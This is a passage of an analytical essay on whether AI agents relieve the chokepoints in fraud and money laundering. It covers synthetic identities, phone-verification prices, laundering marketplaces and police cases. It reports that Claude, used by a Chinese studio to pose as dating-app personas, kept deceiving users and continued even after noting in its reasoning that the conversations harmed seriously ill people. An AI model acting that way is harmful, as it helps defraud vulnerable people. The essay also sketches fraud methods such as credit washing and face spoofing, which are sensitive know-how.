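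Agents might lower the rate at which lenders detect synthetic identities. The Federal Reserve describes software that learns which transactions trigger an alert and keeps below the threshold. But He and Loh's point that automated accounts behave alike also applies to synthetic identities, and thousands of them under one operator are likely to share details. The 2013 ring spread its 7,000 identities over 1,800 mailing addresses, about four to each. Shared addresses were among the links that exposed mule accounts in the Indian data that Ahmad and Deodhar studied, and an operator whose agent can manage ten times as many identities would still have to find more addresses to avoid sharing each one more widely.

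Money is another limit. If each identity buys $50 of goods a month and pays for them, 10,000 identities need $500,000 a month, or $9 million over the 18 months before the first one matures. The gang keeps the goods, but it has to find the cash and sell what it buys.

Agents may save gangs calendar time by helping them reuse an identity. A fraudster who has defaulted can falsely claim identity theft, and if the dispute succeeds, the default no longer affects the identity's credit score. TransUnion calls this credit washing. Written-off debts removed from American credit scores after consumers disputed them rose from $923 million at the end of 2024 to $2.2 billion a year later. Many of those consumers were real people, and some were telling the truth. But 12.5% of accounts opened after such a removal were written off early, against 3.7% of comparable accounts. Disputes consist largely of letters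 and forms, so agents make them less expensive, and a cleaned record spares the gang another long wait. Lenders can treat a recently removed debt as a warning sign.

### Matching names with Social Security numbers

A credit record is weak evidence that a person exists, because a fraudster's own applications can create one. Credit bureaus also tend to assume that the first person to borrow under a Social Security number is its owner. When the real owner applies for credit years later, she is the one who has to prove her identity.

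The Social Security Administration, which issues the numbers, has a better record. In 2008 it began to let paying subscribers check whether a name and date of birth match a number, if the holder consents in writing. A 2018 law required an electronic version, and according to the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper, a pilot was expected in June 2020. The check can expose synthetic identities because a child's number doesn't match an adult's invented name and birthday, and a number the agency hasn't issued doesn't match anyone. An agent that repeats an application with the same details gets the same result.

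The check replaces a cruder one that lenders lost in 2011, when the agency began assigning numbers at random. Until then, the first three digits of a number showed where the agency had issued it, so a lender could notice when they didn't fit the applicant's story. Random assignment also made it harder to spot a number the agency had never issued. ID Analytics estimated that nearly 40% of synthetic identities use a randomly assigned number. Many of these numbers belong to children, since the oldest Americans to receive one at birth turn 18 in 2029.

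Matching protects only the lenders that use it. Socure called the electronic check a useful addition but "not a magic solution", and wanted the government to open it to more industries. Agents make this gap in protection more serious because they can apply to every lender in the country and find those that don't check. A few months of repayments to one of these lenders then improve the record that the others see. A lender that does its own matching is protected from the invented name even if the record looks good, but if it rejects every mismatch, it will also turn away real customers, such as a woman whose Social Security record still has her maiden name.

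Application checks also don't catch the synthetic identities that lenders have already accepted, so lenders would have to match their existing customers too. A person's Social Security record can't show whether a business is real, and the 2013 ring ran 80 sham companies.

Other records can support the match. TransUnion found that 30% to 50% of synthetic identities had no known relatives and no registered vehicle, traits that made an identity up to seven times as likely to be synthetic. The Boston Fed points out that generative AI can invent parents, but it can't easily add a car to a state's register. These traits are still too weak a signal to use alone. If 2% of applicants are synthetic, as Socure assumes for bank accounts, even a sevenfold increase raises the probability to only about 14%, so about six in seven people with these traits are real. TransUnion also found that none of the synthetic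 identities had an open bankruptcy, but neither do most honest people.

Socure proposes that the government freeze the credit record attached to every Social Security number at birth, so that nobody could borrow under it until the child grew up. This control wouldn't depend on each lender's diligence. Parents can already ask the credit bureaus for a freeze, but many don't know they should. Around 2023, Socure believed measures like these could eradicate synthetic identity fraud by 2026, but this has not happened.

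Matching can't stop someone who uses the name, birthday and number of one real person. *AI may be creating new fraudsters, not just enabling existing ones* (Singal, 2026) cites Socure research suggesting that offenders are exploiting genuine identities to get past traditional checks. Gangs that switch to stolen identities lose the main advantage of invented ones, which is that nobody complains. Wider matching, like other identity checks, should therefore make recruited mules more valuable to gangs.

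## Prices and volumes in the markets for accounts and laundering

If recruited mules become more valuable, gangs should have to pay more for accounts. When sellers compete, the price of something anybody can make with cheap labour falls to little more than the cost of that labour. If the price stays high, something else must be scarce, such as people willing to lend their names or risk prison. Asking prices can mislead, as they may have done for stolen passwords.

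There seems to be no published price series for mule accounts. The closest substitutes are the price of a verified phone number and the share of stolen money that launderers keep.

### What a verified phone number costs

Most online platforms text a code to anyone who opens an account, to check that they are a person with a phone. A grey market sells these codes to people who want accounts in bulk. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, Science, 2025) introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of one verification in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms.

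The researchers found 17 sellers and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses data from four of these at any one time. According to COTSI's *Methodology*, a script collects each seller's prices and stock, and the average gives more weight to verifications with more stock. The average could therefore be too low if the codes buyers want sell out while unwanted ones stay in stock.

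In the year to July 2025, a verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan, $3.24 in Australia, $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*. Software does most of the verification in every country, so labour can't explain why it costs 49 times as much in Japan as in Britain. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy one. The averages don't show how much each factor contributes.

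Where SIM cards require identification, sellers can still get them by paying real people to register cards in their own names. The clinic operator in Punjab paid drug users about $6 each for such cards. That is more than the Japanese price of a single verification, but one card can serve hundreds of platforms, so the sellers can spread the cost.

Prices also vary by platform. A verification costs $1.02 on average for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but about $0.10 for X or Instagram. The Jerusalem Post reports that a US number costs about $3 for WhatsApp and $0.08 for X. Jon Roozenbeek, one of the researchers, suggests the messaging apps may vet new users more strictly.

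Messaging apps also show the user's phone number, so a buyer who wants to pass as a local needs a local number. The researchers found that in the 30 days before 61 national elections, the price of a verification in the countries about to vote rose by 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They found no such rise for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in one country works as well in another. A country gains little from strict rules when buyers can use accounts registered in a laxer one.

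Like WhatsApp numbers, mule accounts often have to be local. A country that makes accounts hard to get can therefore expect gangs to pay more to defraud its residents, at least when the victims pay by domestic transfer.

A Russian law gives the most direct evidence that rules affect supply. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers in September 2025. But they kept selling numbers from other countries, and many of these sellers seem to operate from Russia, where the police could reach them. Britain's ban on SIM farms will also test whether rules affect supply.

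A phone verification shows only that somebody could read a text message sent to a certain number at a certain moment. A bank asks for an identity document, often checks the customer's face, and then monitors how the customer uses the account. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media profile, at least 14 times the price of a Japanese phone verification and 700 times that of a British one. A working bank account has to cost more than the documents alone, unless its holder gives it away.

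These prices are small but still well above the cost of a conversation with a victim. At Squire's average of 1.5 cents per conversation, a British verification costs about as much as seven conversations and a Japanese one about as much as 330.

### How launderers divide the work

Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, reported in January 2026 that Chinese-language laundering networks took in $16.1 billion in 2025 through 1,799 active wallets. That was about 20% of the more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency laundering it identified for the year.

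The $16.1 billion could be too high or too low. Launderers send money to one another, so the total may count the same dollar more than once, and it leaves out any wallets that Chainalysis has not linked to a launderer.

The average wallet received about $9 million in the year, roughly 2,000 times what passed through an account in the Indian network. Anybody can create a wallet without giving a name, and a bank can't close it. The scarce accounts are still the named ones at banks and exchanges, where stolen money enters and leaves the cryptocurrency system.

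The networks offer six kinds of service, and Chainalysis measured how long each took to process its first $1 billion.

| Service | Part in the laundering | Days to first $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Account brokers | Rent people's bank and exchange accounts and receive stolen money in them | 843 |
| Mule teams | Pass money through many accounts and wallets, and change cash into cryptocurrency or back | 1,277 |
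| Informal currency desks | Exchange money without checking identities | 1,136 |
| Sellers of tainted cryptocurrency | Sell stolen coins below the market price | 236 |
| Gambling services | Move money in and out as bets and winnings | Not yet reached |
| Mixing and swapping services | Change coins into other coins to obscure their origin | 1,790 |

A scam operation doesn't have to deal with all of these suppliers itself. *The business of exploitation* (Amerhauser and Thill, 2025) describes "gateway companies" that handle communication and payments between scam operations and launderers. Launderers call a mule team a "motorcade". The UN Office on Drugs and Crime describes motorcades as extensions of the account brokers and says they take a cut of what they move. The handler, intermediary and operators of the Indian network divided the work in much the same way.

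The services also differ in how they split and combine payments. The sellers of tainted coins break large sums into small ones. They sent out 467% more payments of under $100 than they received. Mule teams do the same to a lesser degree, while account brokers and currency desks tend to pool many payments and send them on in bulk.

Some of these services already run largely on software. Sellers of tainted coins let customers enter an amount and a destination, and software makes the exchange. In the last quarter of 2025, these sellers cleared very large transfers in an average of 1.6 minutes. Account brokers and mule teams vary much more in speed, and still work mostly by hand because recruits make the transfers from their own accounts. One mule team advertised that same-day jobs depended on whether it had people available, and charged about $4,220 extra for a long-distance trip.

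Launderers have thus automated transfers between wallets much more than transfers through named accounts. These account transfers need only a login, so they may not be harder to automate. The data end in 2025, when good agents were new, and mule teams may have worked by hand only because nobody had yet offered them better tools.

The time each type of service took to reach its first $1 billion doesn't settle the question either. The automated sellers of tainted coins reached it more than five times as fast as the mule teams. But the mixing and swapping services took longer than the mule teams, even though they need no recruits to lend their names, and the gambling services haven't reached it yet. Demand probably explains some of these differences.

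### Deposits in place of trust

Criminals who trade with strangers cannot go to court if they are cheated, so a launderer who receives $50,000 of stolen money can keep it. A guarantee platform solves this problem by holding a deposit that the launderer loses if he cheats.

TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes the usual steps in a sale. The seller registers and pays a deposit, which is larger for riskier services. Once the seller and a buyer agree on a deal, the buyer pays the platform, and an administrator supervises the exchange in a shared chat. The administrator releases the payment after the seller delivers. If there is a dispute, the administrator can refund the buyer from the seller's deposit.

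The deposit works as a bond, because a launderer with $20,000 on deposit has nothing to gain by stealing $10,000 from a customer. If he returns each customer's money within an hour, he can safely handle many times his deposit in a day, so faster launderers need less capital for the same turnover.

TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency, says that sellers of cybercrime services often deposit thousands of dollars and launderers tens of thousands or more. That fits the theory, because launderers hold customers' money and can steal more. Recorded Future's *Inside Tajin Group’s Phishing and Money Laundering Network* (2026) gives lower figures, with most sellers depositing between a few hundred dollars and a thousand. This may be because many small sellers offer data or phone numbers rather than laundering. One phishing and laundering group said it had deposited nearly $209,000.

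Agents could write advertisements, answer customers and handle routine disputes. They could also write unlimited false reviews, and as reviews became worthless, customers would rely more on deposits. That would favour launderers who already have capital and a long record, and make it harder for newcomers with many agents but no money to enter the trade.

### What happened when the largest marketplace closed

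Huione Guarantee, part of a Cambodian conglomerate, was the largest of these marketplaces. In RUSI's *Multi-Billion Dollar Guarantee Marketplaces Exploit Stablecoins for Scams*, Tom Robinson of the tracing company Elliptic estimates that it has handled at least $31 billion in transactions since 2021. In May 2025 the US Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, proposed cutting the conglomerate off from American banks. Telegram, the messaging service that hosted the marketplace, then banned thousands of its channels, and Huione Guarantee announced that it was closing. FinCEN's *Imposition of Special Measure regarding Huione Group* (2025) made the banking cutoff final in October.

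According to The Hacker News (2026), Huione had bought 30% of a rival, Tudou Guarantee, in December 2024, and Robinson says it now encouraged its sellers to move there. d'Eon (2026), in *The Tudou Succession*, reports that Tudou's activity rose about seventyfold and that more than 30 marketplaces were competing for the displaced sellers within weeks. On the day Telegram banned Huione's channels, it also banned those of another rival, Xinbi Guarantee, but Xinbi rebuilt them within days. TRM Labs found that Xinbi's daily inflows nearly doubled between May and December 2025.

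Tudou in turn closed in January 2026 after Chinese police pressured it. Elliptic expected Tudou's business to spread across dozens of marketplaces, according to American Banker's *$12 billion crypto scam market Tudou shuts down*. Much of it went to Xinbi. Three other marketplaces each announced that they had bought Tudou's assets, and one offered Tudou's former sellers three months without fees and paid cash for referrals.

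These offers, in which marketplaces paid to attract sellers, suggest that launderers and their accounts were scarcer than places to trade. Chainalysis likewise found that most sellers advertise on several platforms and don't depend on any one of them. Recorded Future describes a stricter rule of one platform at a time, but the group it followed moved to Xinbi without trouble around May 2026, a month after stopping work on another platform. The Record's *Chinese money launderers moved more than $16 billion of illicit crypto* sums up Chainalysis's finding as sellers having "simply migrated".

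They could migrate so easily partly because Telegram stopped trying to prevent it. Robinson reports that the company decided to tolerate guarantee marketplaces, arguing that they help Chinese users get around limits on sending money abroad. Closing one marketplace achieves little when the same host lets another open, but this case doesn't show what would happen if the host kept closing them.

It is also unclear whether the total volume recovered. TRM Labs shows that Xinbi and smaller marketplaces gained share as Huione and Tudou lost it, but their shares could have risen even if the whole market shrank. Robinson puts Tudou's total at $14.6 billion, or about $60 million a day if nearly all of it came in the eight months after Huione closed. In 2026 he put Xinbi at $35 million a day. The difference may have gone to smaller marketplaces or private deals, or some customers may have left.

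Estimates of volume are too uncertain to settle this. Robinson put Xinbi's total since 2022 at $21 billion, and the US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* put it at more than $24 billion in September 2026. *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee* (Muncaster, 2026) reports a TRM Labs estimate of more than $36 billion. Differences in counting may explain much of the gap. TRM Labs' earlier study put Xinbi's volume at $17.9 billion but reported that its wallets had received $8.9 billion, so the larger figure seems to count each dollar both when it arrived and when it left.

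The Treasury sanctioned Xinbi on 9 September 2026, and American authorities seized $52.8 million from 52 wallets the same day (Reddick, 2026, *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy*). That is about a day and a half of Xinbi's turnover. The platform had more than 4,600 sellers the week before. Its main Telegram channel went offline, and its administrators told users they would switch to a different dollar-linked cryptocurrency that is harder to seize. Robinson expected them to try to rebuild but thought the sanctions would make it very difficult.

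Closing a marketplace still harms launderers' business. After the 2025 bans, administrators warned users of slower and poorer service. A seller who moves to another marketplace may have to find a new deposit and win over new customers. TRM Labs says investigators can follow the money more easily when a launderer works outside a platform, because the platform's shared wallets mix many customers' payments. If the harm were large, launderers would have raised their commissions after each closure, but none of these sources compares commissions before and after.

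### What the commission pays for

Launderers mostly charge a share of the money they move. *Takeaways from our money laundering investigation* (2025), a summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a Huione company that matched criminals with people who controlled bank accounts. The company might take 15% to launder money in the United States and pass some of that on to the account owners. The full investigation, reprinted in NZ Herald, drew on launderers' documents and interviews with a few scammers and launderers, so the 15% is an example, not a measured average. It is higher than the 8% that Krebs found American mules keeping in 2010, which makes sense if it also includes the matchmaker's cut.

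Figures from the Indian network allow a rough estimate of labour's share of a commission. An operator ran about ten accounts, which moved an average of $4,500 each, so a 10% commission on the $45,000 total would be $4,500. If the accounts last a week, the operator costs $50 a day, and recruiting each account holder takes a day at the same wage, labour costs $850, or 19% of the commission. If agents did all this work at no cost and the launderer passed on the whole saving, the commission would fall from 10% to about 8%.

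The rest has to cover the account holders' pay, the launderer's profit and the money that banks freeze on the way. Account holders take some risk by renting out their names. Chainalysis found advertisements telling recruits that they would bear all the legal consequences and financial losses if the authorities stepped in. Recruits who understand this risk will want to be paid for it, even if they do little work.

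The price of tainted cryptocurrency is the best evidence that commissions pay mainly for risk. Sellers sometimes offer stolen coins 10% to 20% below the market rate, and Chainalysis interprets the discount as compensation for possible prosecution and seizure. Software handles many of these sales, so they involve hardly any labour. A buyer who pays $85 for $100 of stolen coins breaks even if 15% of such coins are later frozen. Buyers want a profit, so they probably expect to lose less than the discount.

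These are advertised discounts, and the service differs from a mule team's because the buyer takes over the tainted coins instead of handing back clean money. Still, a nearly automatic service costs about as much as one that needs recruits, drivers and cash withdrawals. If labour set the price, the automatic service would be far cheaper.

Agents could still reduce commissions by lowering the risk or hiding it from mules. Recruits who see no danger don't ask to be paid for it, so better deception would reduce the mules' share. Speed could also help launderers, because a bank can freeze only the money still in the account. Mule teams now have to wait until their recruits are available, and an agent that moved the money within two minutes instead of 20 would lose less of it. The gain would shrink if banks delayed such transfers or learned to recognise them by their speed.

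Commissions also depend on demand for moving money out of China, which has nothing to do with fraud. China limits how much money its citizens can send abroad, and Tom Keatinge, a specialist in financial crime at the research institute RUSI, told Chainalysis that wealthy people trying to evade those limits supply much of the cash that the networks use. A launderer can sell a fraudster's dollars to somebody who wants dollars outside China and earn money from both. If more people wanted to move money out, launderers could charge fraudsters less even if mules stayed as scarce.

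A change in commissions would be one of the earliest signs of how agents are affecting this business. Commissions should rise if agents persuade more victims to pay than mule accounts can handle, and fall if agents can open and run accounts themselves. Losses take months to appear in official figures, but many launderers advertise their exchange rates, so researchers could collect these rates daily, as the Cambridge index already does for phone verifications.

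## Police cases and misuse reports

If labour is a small part of what launderers charge, criminals have little reason to hurry to replace it. Cases from police and AI companies give some idea of how much of it they have replaced. In many of them, a person asks AI for a reply, a picture or a piece of code and then decides what to do with it. AI makes that person faster, but the gang still needs them, whereas an autonomous agent would do the work without them. One test for an autonomous agent is whether the work would continue if all the staff went home for the night.

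### Scam conversations that run by themselves

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes four fraud operations that used Claude, the company's AI model. One was a Telegram bot with more than 10,000 monthly users, which its operators marketed to romance scammers. On request, it wrote compliments in several languages for scammers to send to victims, and its advertising recommended Claude for its emotional intelligence. The scammer still had to find the victim, send the message and ask for the money, so the bot was a tool rather than an autonomous agent. At about that time, insiders told Gressel and colleagues that the compounds used AI in much the same way.

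The other three operations were a shop for stolen credit cards, a system for sorting stolen browsing data into profiles of victims, and a service selling synthetic identities. The last would matter most for mule accounts, but Anthropic gives it one sentence, reporting that somebody had launched the service with Claude's help. The details below it duplicate those of the card shop and don't include how many identities the service produced or whether any bank accepted one.

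Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an app studio in China that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages. Nobody had to approve the messages, so the conversations would have continued overnight without staff.

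The personas sent about 170,000 messages a day. The studio would have needed about 140 workers to handle that volume at the load assumed in the earlier cost comparison, 1,200 exchanges a day for each worker. Two weeks of messages would have cost about $12,000 at the average price in Squire's test, about half a cent per exchange, and perhaps ten times that if the conversations were long. Gressel and colleagues had not heard of any software that ran the whole trust-building stage by itself, but this studio left thousands of such conversations to a model. Anthropic gives no revenue figures to show whether the conversations made money.

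The studio still hired people. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, which would mean some 1,600 people if the proportion held across all the apps. They made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince doubters that the apps were genuine, and the studio paid them for each message, call and follow. Their messages were partly automated, because a smaller model from another company suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

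The studio also had less use for mule accounts than a scam compound does, because its customers paid for coins inside the apps and the money could arrive through app stores and payment companies. It depended on Apple and Google to list its apps, and it worked to hide from their reviewers what the apps did and that the apps were related.

### What one company can see

The dating network used models from several companies, and Anthropic passed its findings to the others because it could act only against the accounts using Claude. Each company can see only how its own models are used, and none of them can see a gang that runs an open model on its own computers. Anthropic also says it picked its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The cases are therefore evidence of what criminals can do, but they cannot be used to estimate how many criminals do it.

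Claude's safeguards did little to stop the conversations. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing app, and Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude noted the harm in its reasoning, including harm to users who had disclosed a serious illness, but continued. Gressel and colleagues had found the same weakness in content filters.

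Closing the studio's accounts was more effective, but criminals can buy access to AI through accounts in other names. The studio reached Claude through resellers, and Anthropic reports that such services create thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen cards. In an unrelated case, a banned operator returned within days. A gang that replaces its workers with commercial models therefore also needs a steady supply of AI accounts.

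Anthropic does not describe an agent opening a bank account or moving stolen money in any of these fraud cases. AI has acted more independently in hacking. One criminal in the 2025 report used Claude to break into computer systems and demand ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000 in bitcoin, which needs no mule. The scheme may have affected 17 organisations or more in a month. These are only a few cases, but they fit the theory that the need for bank accounts limits fraud.

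### What criminals tell each other

Researchers can find misuse that AI companies miss by reading what criminals write to one another. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a Cambridge archive of cybercrime forums and found 97,895 threads discussing AI that were started between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and December 2025. Software sorted the threads by topic, and two researchers analysed 3,203 of them closely.

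Forum members used AI mainly in schemes they had already automated and that earned little per attempt. They generated web pages to collect advertising money, ran social media bots, wrote e-books and chatted with the customers of sexual and romance scams. Those who wrote code used AI much as honest programmers do. Beginners who hoped AI would make them hackers were mostly disappointed.

The most relevant finding for mule networks is that Hughes and colleagues found almost no discussion of agents that handle the logistics of crime, and no market for AI services that cash out stolen money. They argue that if such services worked, somebody would be selling them or writing guides to them, as forum members have done with earlier tools.

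That argument is stronger for hacking than for laundering. The forums were open to anyone, and Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups or larger gangs. Mule teams and account brokers find their customers on Telegram, in the marketplaces that replaced Huione Guarantee, so a good tool for running mule accounts could spread among them without anyone mentioning it on a hacking forum. The dating studio was also a company with staff rather than a hobbyist looking for advice. But its business does match the pattern on the forums, because fake dating profiles are an old trick that earns a little from each of many users.

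Hughes and colleagues extended their sample to July 2026 and found that many forum members had adopted AI coding tools. Some discussed agents, mostly for dull administrative work and for running bots. They also talked much more about phone farms, which are sets of handsets that one person uses to run many accounts. If software becomes cheap and every account still needs a phone, criminals will probably buy more phones.

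Similarly, some romance scammers on the forums believed that their customers had become suspicious of chatbots, or now paid for openly artificial companions instead. Forum members advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more. Proof that a real person is present becomes more valuable when conversation costs almost nothing, which may be why the dating studio paid for video calls.

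Hughes and colleagues found forum members complaining that tricks for getting around a model's restrictions rarely lasted more than a week, and they conclude that this difficulty keeps many small criminals from expanding. That may be true of requests for malicious code, but the dating studio needed no such trick because it asked the model only for friendly conversation.

### Nearly five times as many reports

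British figures seem to show a much faster change. The City of London Police, who lead on fraud nationally, counted 956 reports in which victims named AI as a factor in the year to March 2026, up 395% from 193 the year before. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary*, published in December 2026, quotes a 370% rise from the full version of the same police assessment. Either way, reports increased almost fivefold. Losses in these cases rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, and the average loss from about £6,200 to £10,000.

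Reports of AI use in fraud would increase if criminals used AI more, but also if victims noticed it or mentioned it more often. If 10,000 frauds involved AI each year, and 2% of victims said so in the first year and 10% in the second, the number of reports would rise from 200 to 1,000 without any change in the crime. Reports could also fall while criminals use AI more, because fewer victims may recognise fake videos and voices as they improve.

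Victims also see only part of the fraud. They most often reported investment scams in which a video showed a celebrity recommending the scheme. A victim can later find out that the video was fake, but cannot tell whether a person or an agent ran the account that received the money. The figures therefore contain almost no information about the automation of mule accounts.

The numbers are also small. More than 180,000 victims received an outcome to their reports in the first half of 2026, according to the City of London Police. If that pace is typical, the 956 reports are about one in 380. Total fraud has grown far more slowly. FinTech Global's *UK fraud hits record high as AI accelerates crime* reports that Cifas recorded more than 444,000 cases in 2025, a record, but only 6% more than in 2024. The two sources count different things, since Cifas collects cases from companies and 72% of them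 involved identity fraud or the takeover of an existing account. Still, the total would probably have risen faster if AI had caused a lot of additional fraud. AI has probably mostly changed how criminals carry out frauds they would have committed anyway.

The reported sums are larger in the United States. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI received over 22,000 complaints mentioning AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. The FBI thinks these figures may be too low. It could confirm the use of AI in $632 million, or about 7%, of the $8.6 billion that Americans lost to investment scams. This was the first year the FBI published such a count, so there is no trend yet.

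Official assessments differ on how much has changed. The National Assessment Centre (2026), a British government body that analyses serious crime, judged that criminals use generative AI to improve existing frauds, not to create new ones. It listed one use relevant to mule accounts, creating fake identities for bank and phone applications, but gave no numbers. The National Crime Agency's *National Strategic Assessment 2026 of Serious and Organised Crime* (2026) makes the stronger claim that technology is transforming organised crime on a large scale. Technology is a broader term than AI, so both assessments could be right.

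Interpol makes the strongest claims. According to the business news site ZAWYA, its 2026 assessment says that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud, and that agents can plan and carry out a whole campaign by themselves. AI may not be the cause of the higher profits, because gangs that were already large and profitable are probably more likely to buy AI tools. The claim about agents describes what they are able to do, and nothing on the forums or in Anthropic's fraud cases shows them running a whole campaign alone.

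### Gambling rings in Vietnam

Police in Vietnam have described operations much closer to the mule business. In 2025, they charged 21 people in the northern province of Thai Binh over a gambling website with more than a million user accounts. According to VietnamPlus' *Police dismantle large-scale gambling ring using AI for money laundering*, the leaders hired people to open bank accounts to receive gamblers' stakes. A man in Taiwan then moved the money between the accounts from his computers. Vietnamese banks ask for a face check on transfers of VND10 million (about $390) or more, and the ring used AI-generated videos of the account holders' faces so that the holders didn't have to be there.

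In this ring too, a person made the transfers and used AI as a tool. AI videos meant the account holder did not have to be present for each large payment. This helps a launderer because a holder who has to appear every time can refuse, ask for more money or go to the police. But each video imitated a real customer whose name was on the account, and the ring still had to find and pay that customer.

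In June 2026, police in another province, Thanh Hoa, broke up a ring that traded bank accounts for use in gambling and money laundering. VietNamNet's *Triệt phá đường dây gần 1.000 tài khoản* (2026) puts the number of accounts at nearly 1,000 and reports that this ring also used software to fake face data. *Bài 1* (2026), in the Ho Chi Minh City police newspaper Báo Công An Thành phố Hồ Chí Minh, puts it at more than 1,000.

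OECD's *AI-Powered Biometric Spoofing Used to Steal Over 1,000 Bank Accounts in Vietnam*, an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes the same case as theft. An AI model wrote the entry, but the two Vietnamese newspapers describe people buying and selling accounts. The difference matters because people who willingly sell their accounts don't complain to the bank.

Accounts are easier to trade when the buyer can imitate the holder's face, because otherwise a buyer who wants to make large transfers has to stay in touch with the seller. The trade is older than this technique and used to need a lot of labour. The Investor's *Police bust massive bank account trading ring* describes a group that obtained about 3,000 accounts from more than 600 people from 2020 onwards, or about five per person. Its collectors visited the provinces every day to get them.

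### The Ha Tinh ring in numbers

The best figures come from Ha Tinh province. *Transnational money laundering ring worth over $38 mln dismantled* (Nguyễn, 2026) describes a ring that five people from Taiwan ran from rented flats in Ho Chi Minh City. The ring started in April 2026 and moved more than VND1 trillion (over $38 million) for gambling websites through 266 bank accounts in just over two months, before police raided it in early June. Police summoned 36 suspects and seized 266 phones used only for laundering.

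| | Thai Binh | Ha Tinh |
|---|---|---|
| Bank accounts | Over 500 | 266 |
| Suspects | 21 | 36 |
| Period | September 2024 to April 2025 | April to early June 2026 |
| Money moved | Over $39 million | Over $38 million |
| Accounts per suspect | 24 | 7 |
| Money per account | $78,000 | $143,000 |
| Money per suspect | $1.9 million | $1.1 million |

The Thai Binh amounts are probably too low. Police estimated that the ring laundered over VND200 billion a month, which over eight months would be VND1.6 trillion, or about $125,000 per account. Suspect counts are also only a rough measure of the workforce, since police rarely catch everyone and some suspects may only have lent their names.

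The Ha Tinh figure of $143,000 per account and the Indian network's average of $4,500 are not directly comparable, although the first is more than 30 times the second. The Indian average divides the victims' losses by the number of accounts, so it counts each stolen dollar once. The Ha Tinh figure is based on the value of all transactions, so it counts the same dollar again each time launderers move it through another account.

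| Accounts each sum passes through | Money entering the network | Per account |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $38 million | $143,000 |
| 3 | $12.7 million | $48,000 |
| 5 | $7.6 million | $29,000 |

Even with five accounts in each chain, an account in Ha Tinh handled about six times as much new money as one in India, most likely because gamblers pay willingly. Banks freeze accounts when fraud victims complain, but gamblers who lose usually have no reason to complain. Some of the total may also have gone back to gamblers as winnings. The Ha Tinh figure is therefore a poor guide to how much money an account can move for a scam compound.

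Each account had a transaction limit of between $38,000 and $114,000, according to Nguyễn. If these were daily limits, the average account moved in two months what it could have moved in one to four days, so something other than the limits must have restricted the ring, such as the amount of money its customers supplied, the speed of its staff or a wish not to attract attention.

### What agents would have replaced

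The Ha Tinh case involved about seven accounts per suspect, close to the eight to twelve that each operator in the Indian network ran. In both cases, people appear to have made the transfers by hand. An agent could do most of that work, including making the transfers, keeping the records and deciding which account to use next. With agents, the five leaders might not have needed most of the other 31 suspects.

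The saving in wages would have been small. If each of the 31 staff earned an illustrative $1,000 a month, two months' wages would have cost the ring $62,000, or 0.2% of the $38 million. If only $7.6 million was new money and the ring charged a 10% commission on it, wages would have been about 8% of the commission. At $100 each, the phones would have cost $27,000, almost half as much as the wages.

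The ring's leaders rented flats where they could supervise their Vietnamese staff directly, presumably in part to stop them from stealing the money. Replacing the staff with agents might also have reduced the risk of theft and left fewer people who could give evidence against the leaders. But an agent that runs on a commercial model leaves a record, and Hughes and colleagues point out that the police could use AI companies to monitor criminals.

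The ring hired people to register SIM cards in their own names, then used the cards to open the accounts. Its 266 accounts would have required about 53 people at five accounts each, the rate in the ring that sent collectors to the provinces, or about 140 at the Singapore network's rate of just under two each. An agent might have recruited some of these people, but the ring would still have needed their names and a phone for every account.

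Even without agents, moving stolen money sometimes takes very few people. Vinh and Doan reported in Tuoi Tre News in February 2026 that a fraud network had taken about $3.85 million from more than 1,200 victims since early 2025. Two suspects in Vietnam managed all the electronic transactions and converted the money into other assets. The Vietnamese side received 34% of the profits, and a group in Cambodia received the rest. Since two people could handle all the transfers, the Vietnamese share probably paid mainly for access to Vietnamese accounts and for the risk of arrest.

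Some launderers get accounts with help from inside the bank. Phạm (2026), in *Triệt phá đường dây rửa tiền, lừa đảo hơn 67.000 tỉ đồng*, reports that police in Da Nang charged two more bank employees in a laundering case involving over VND67 trillion, or about $2.5 billion. Police accuse them of helping to open accounts against the rules. An agent could offer a bank clerk a bribe, but clerks who can approve accounts would be as scarce as before, and they may demand larger bribes if agents bring them more customers.

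Launderers also still seem to want the real account holder to take part. Linh (2026), in *Công an sẽ điều tra nếu người dân xác thực khuôn mặt*, reports that in October 2026 police warned people not to hand over authentication codes or confirm transfers themselves if they didn't know where the money came from. Police said they would investigate anyone who used their own face to approve such a transfer. More than a year after the Thai Binh ring imitated its account holders, police evidently still expected other launderers to ask account holders to approve transfers themselves.

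## Changes in banking rules as tests of the chokepoints

The Vietnamese launderers imitated their account holders' faces because of a rule that the State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, had introduced the year before. Rules like this are the closest thing to an experiment on chokepoints. If a regulator makes one input harder to get and fraud falls, fraudsters probably depended on that input. The results are usually hard to interpret, because regulators tend to change several things at once and fraudsters adapt.

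### What each control costs a fraudster

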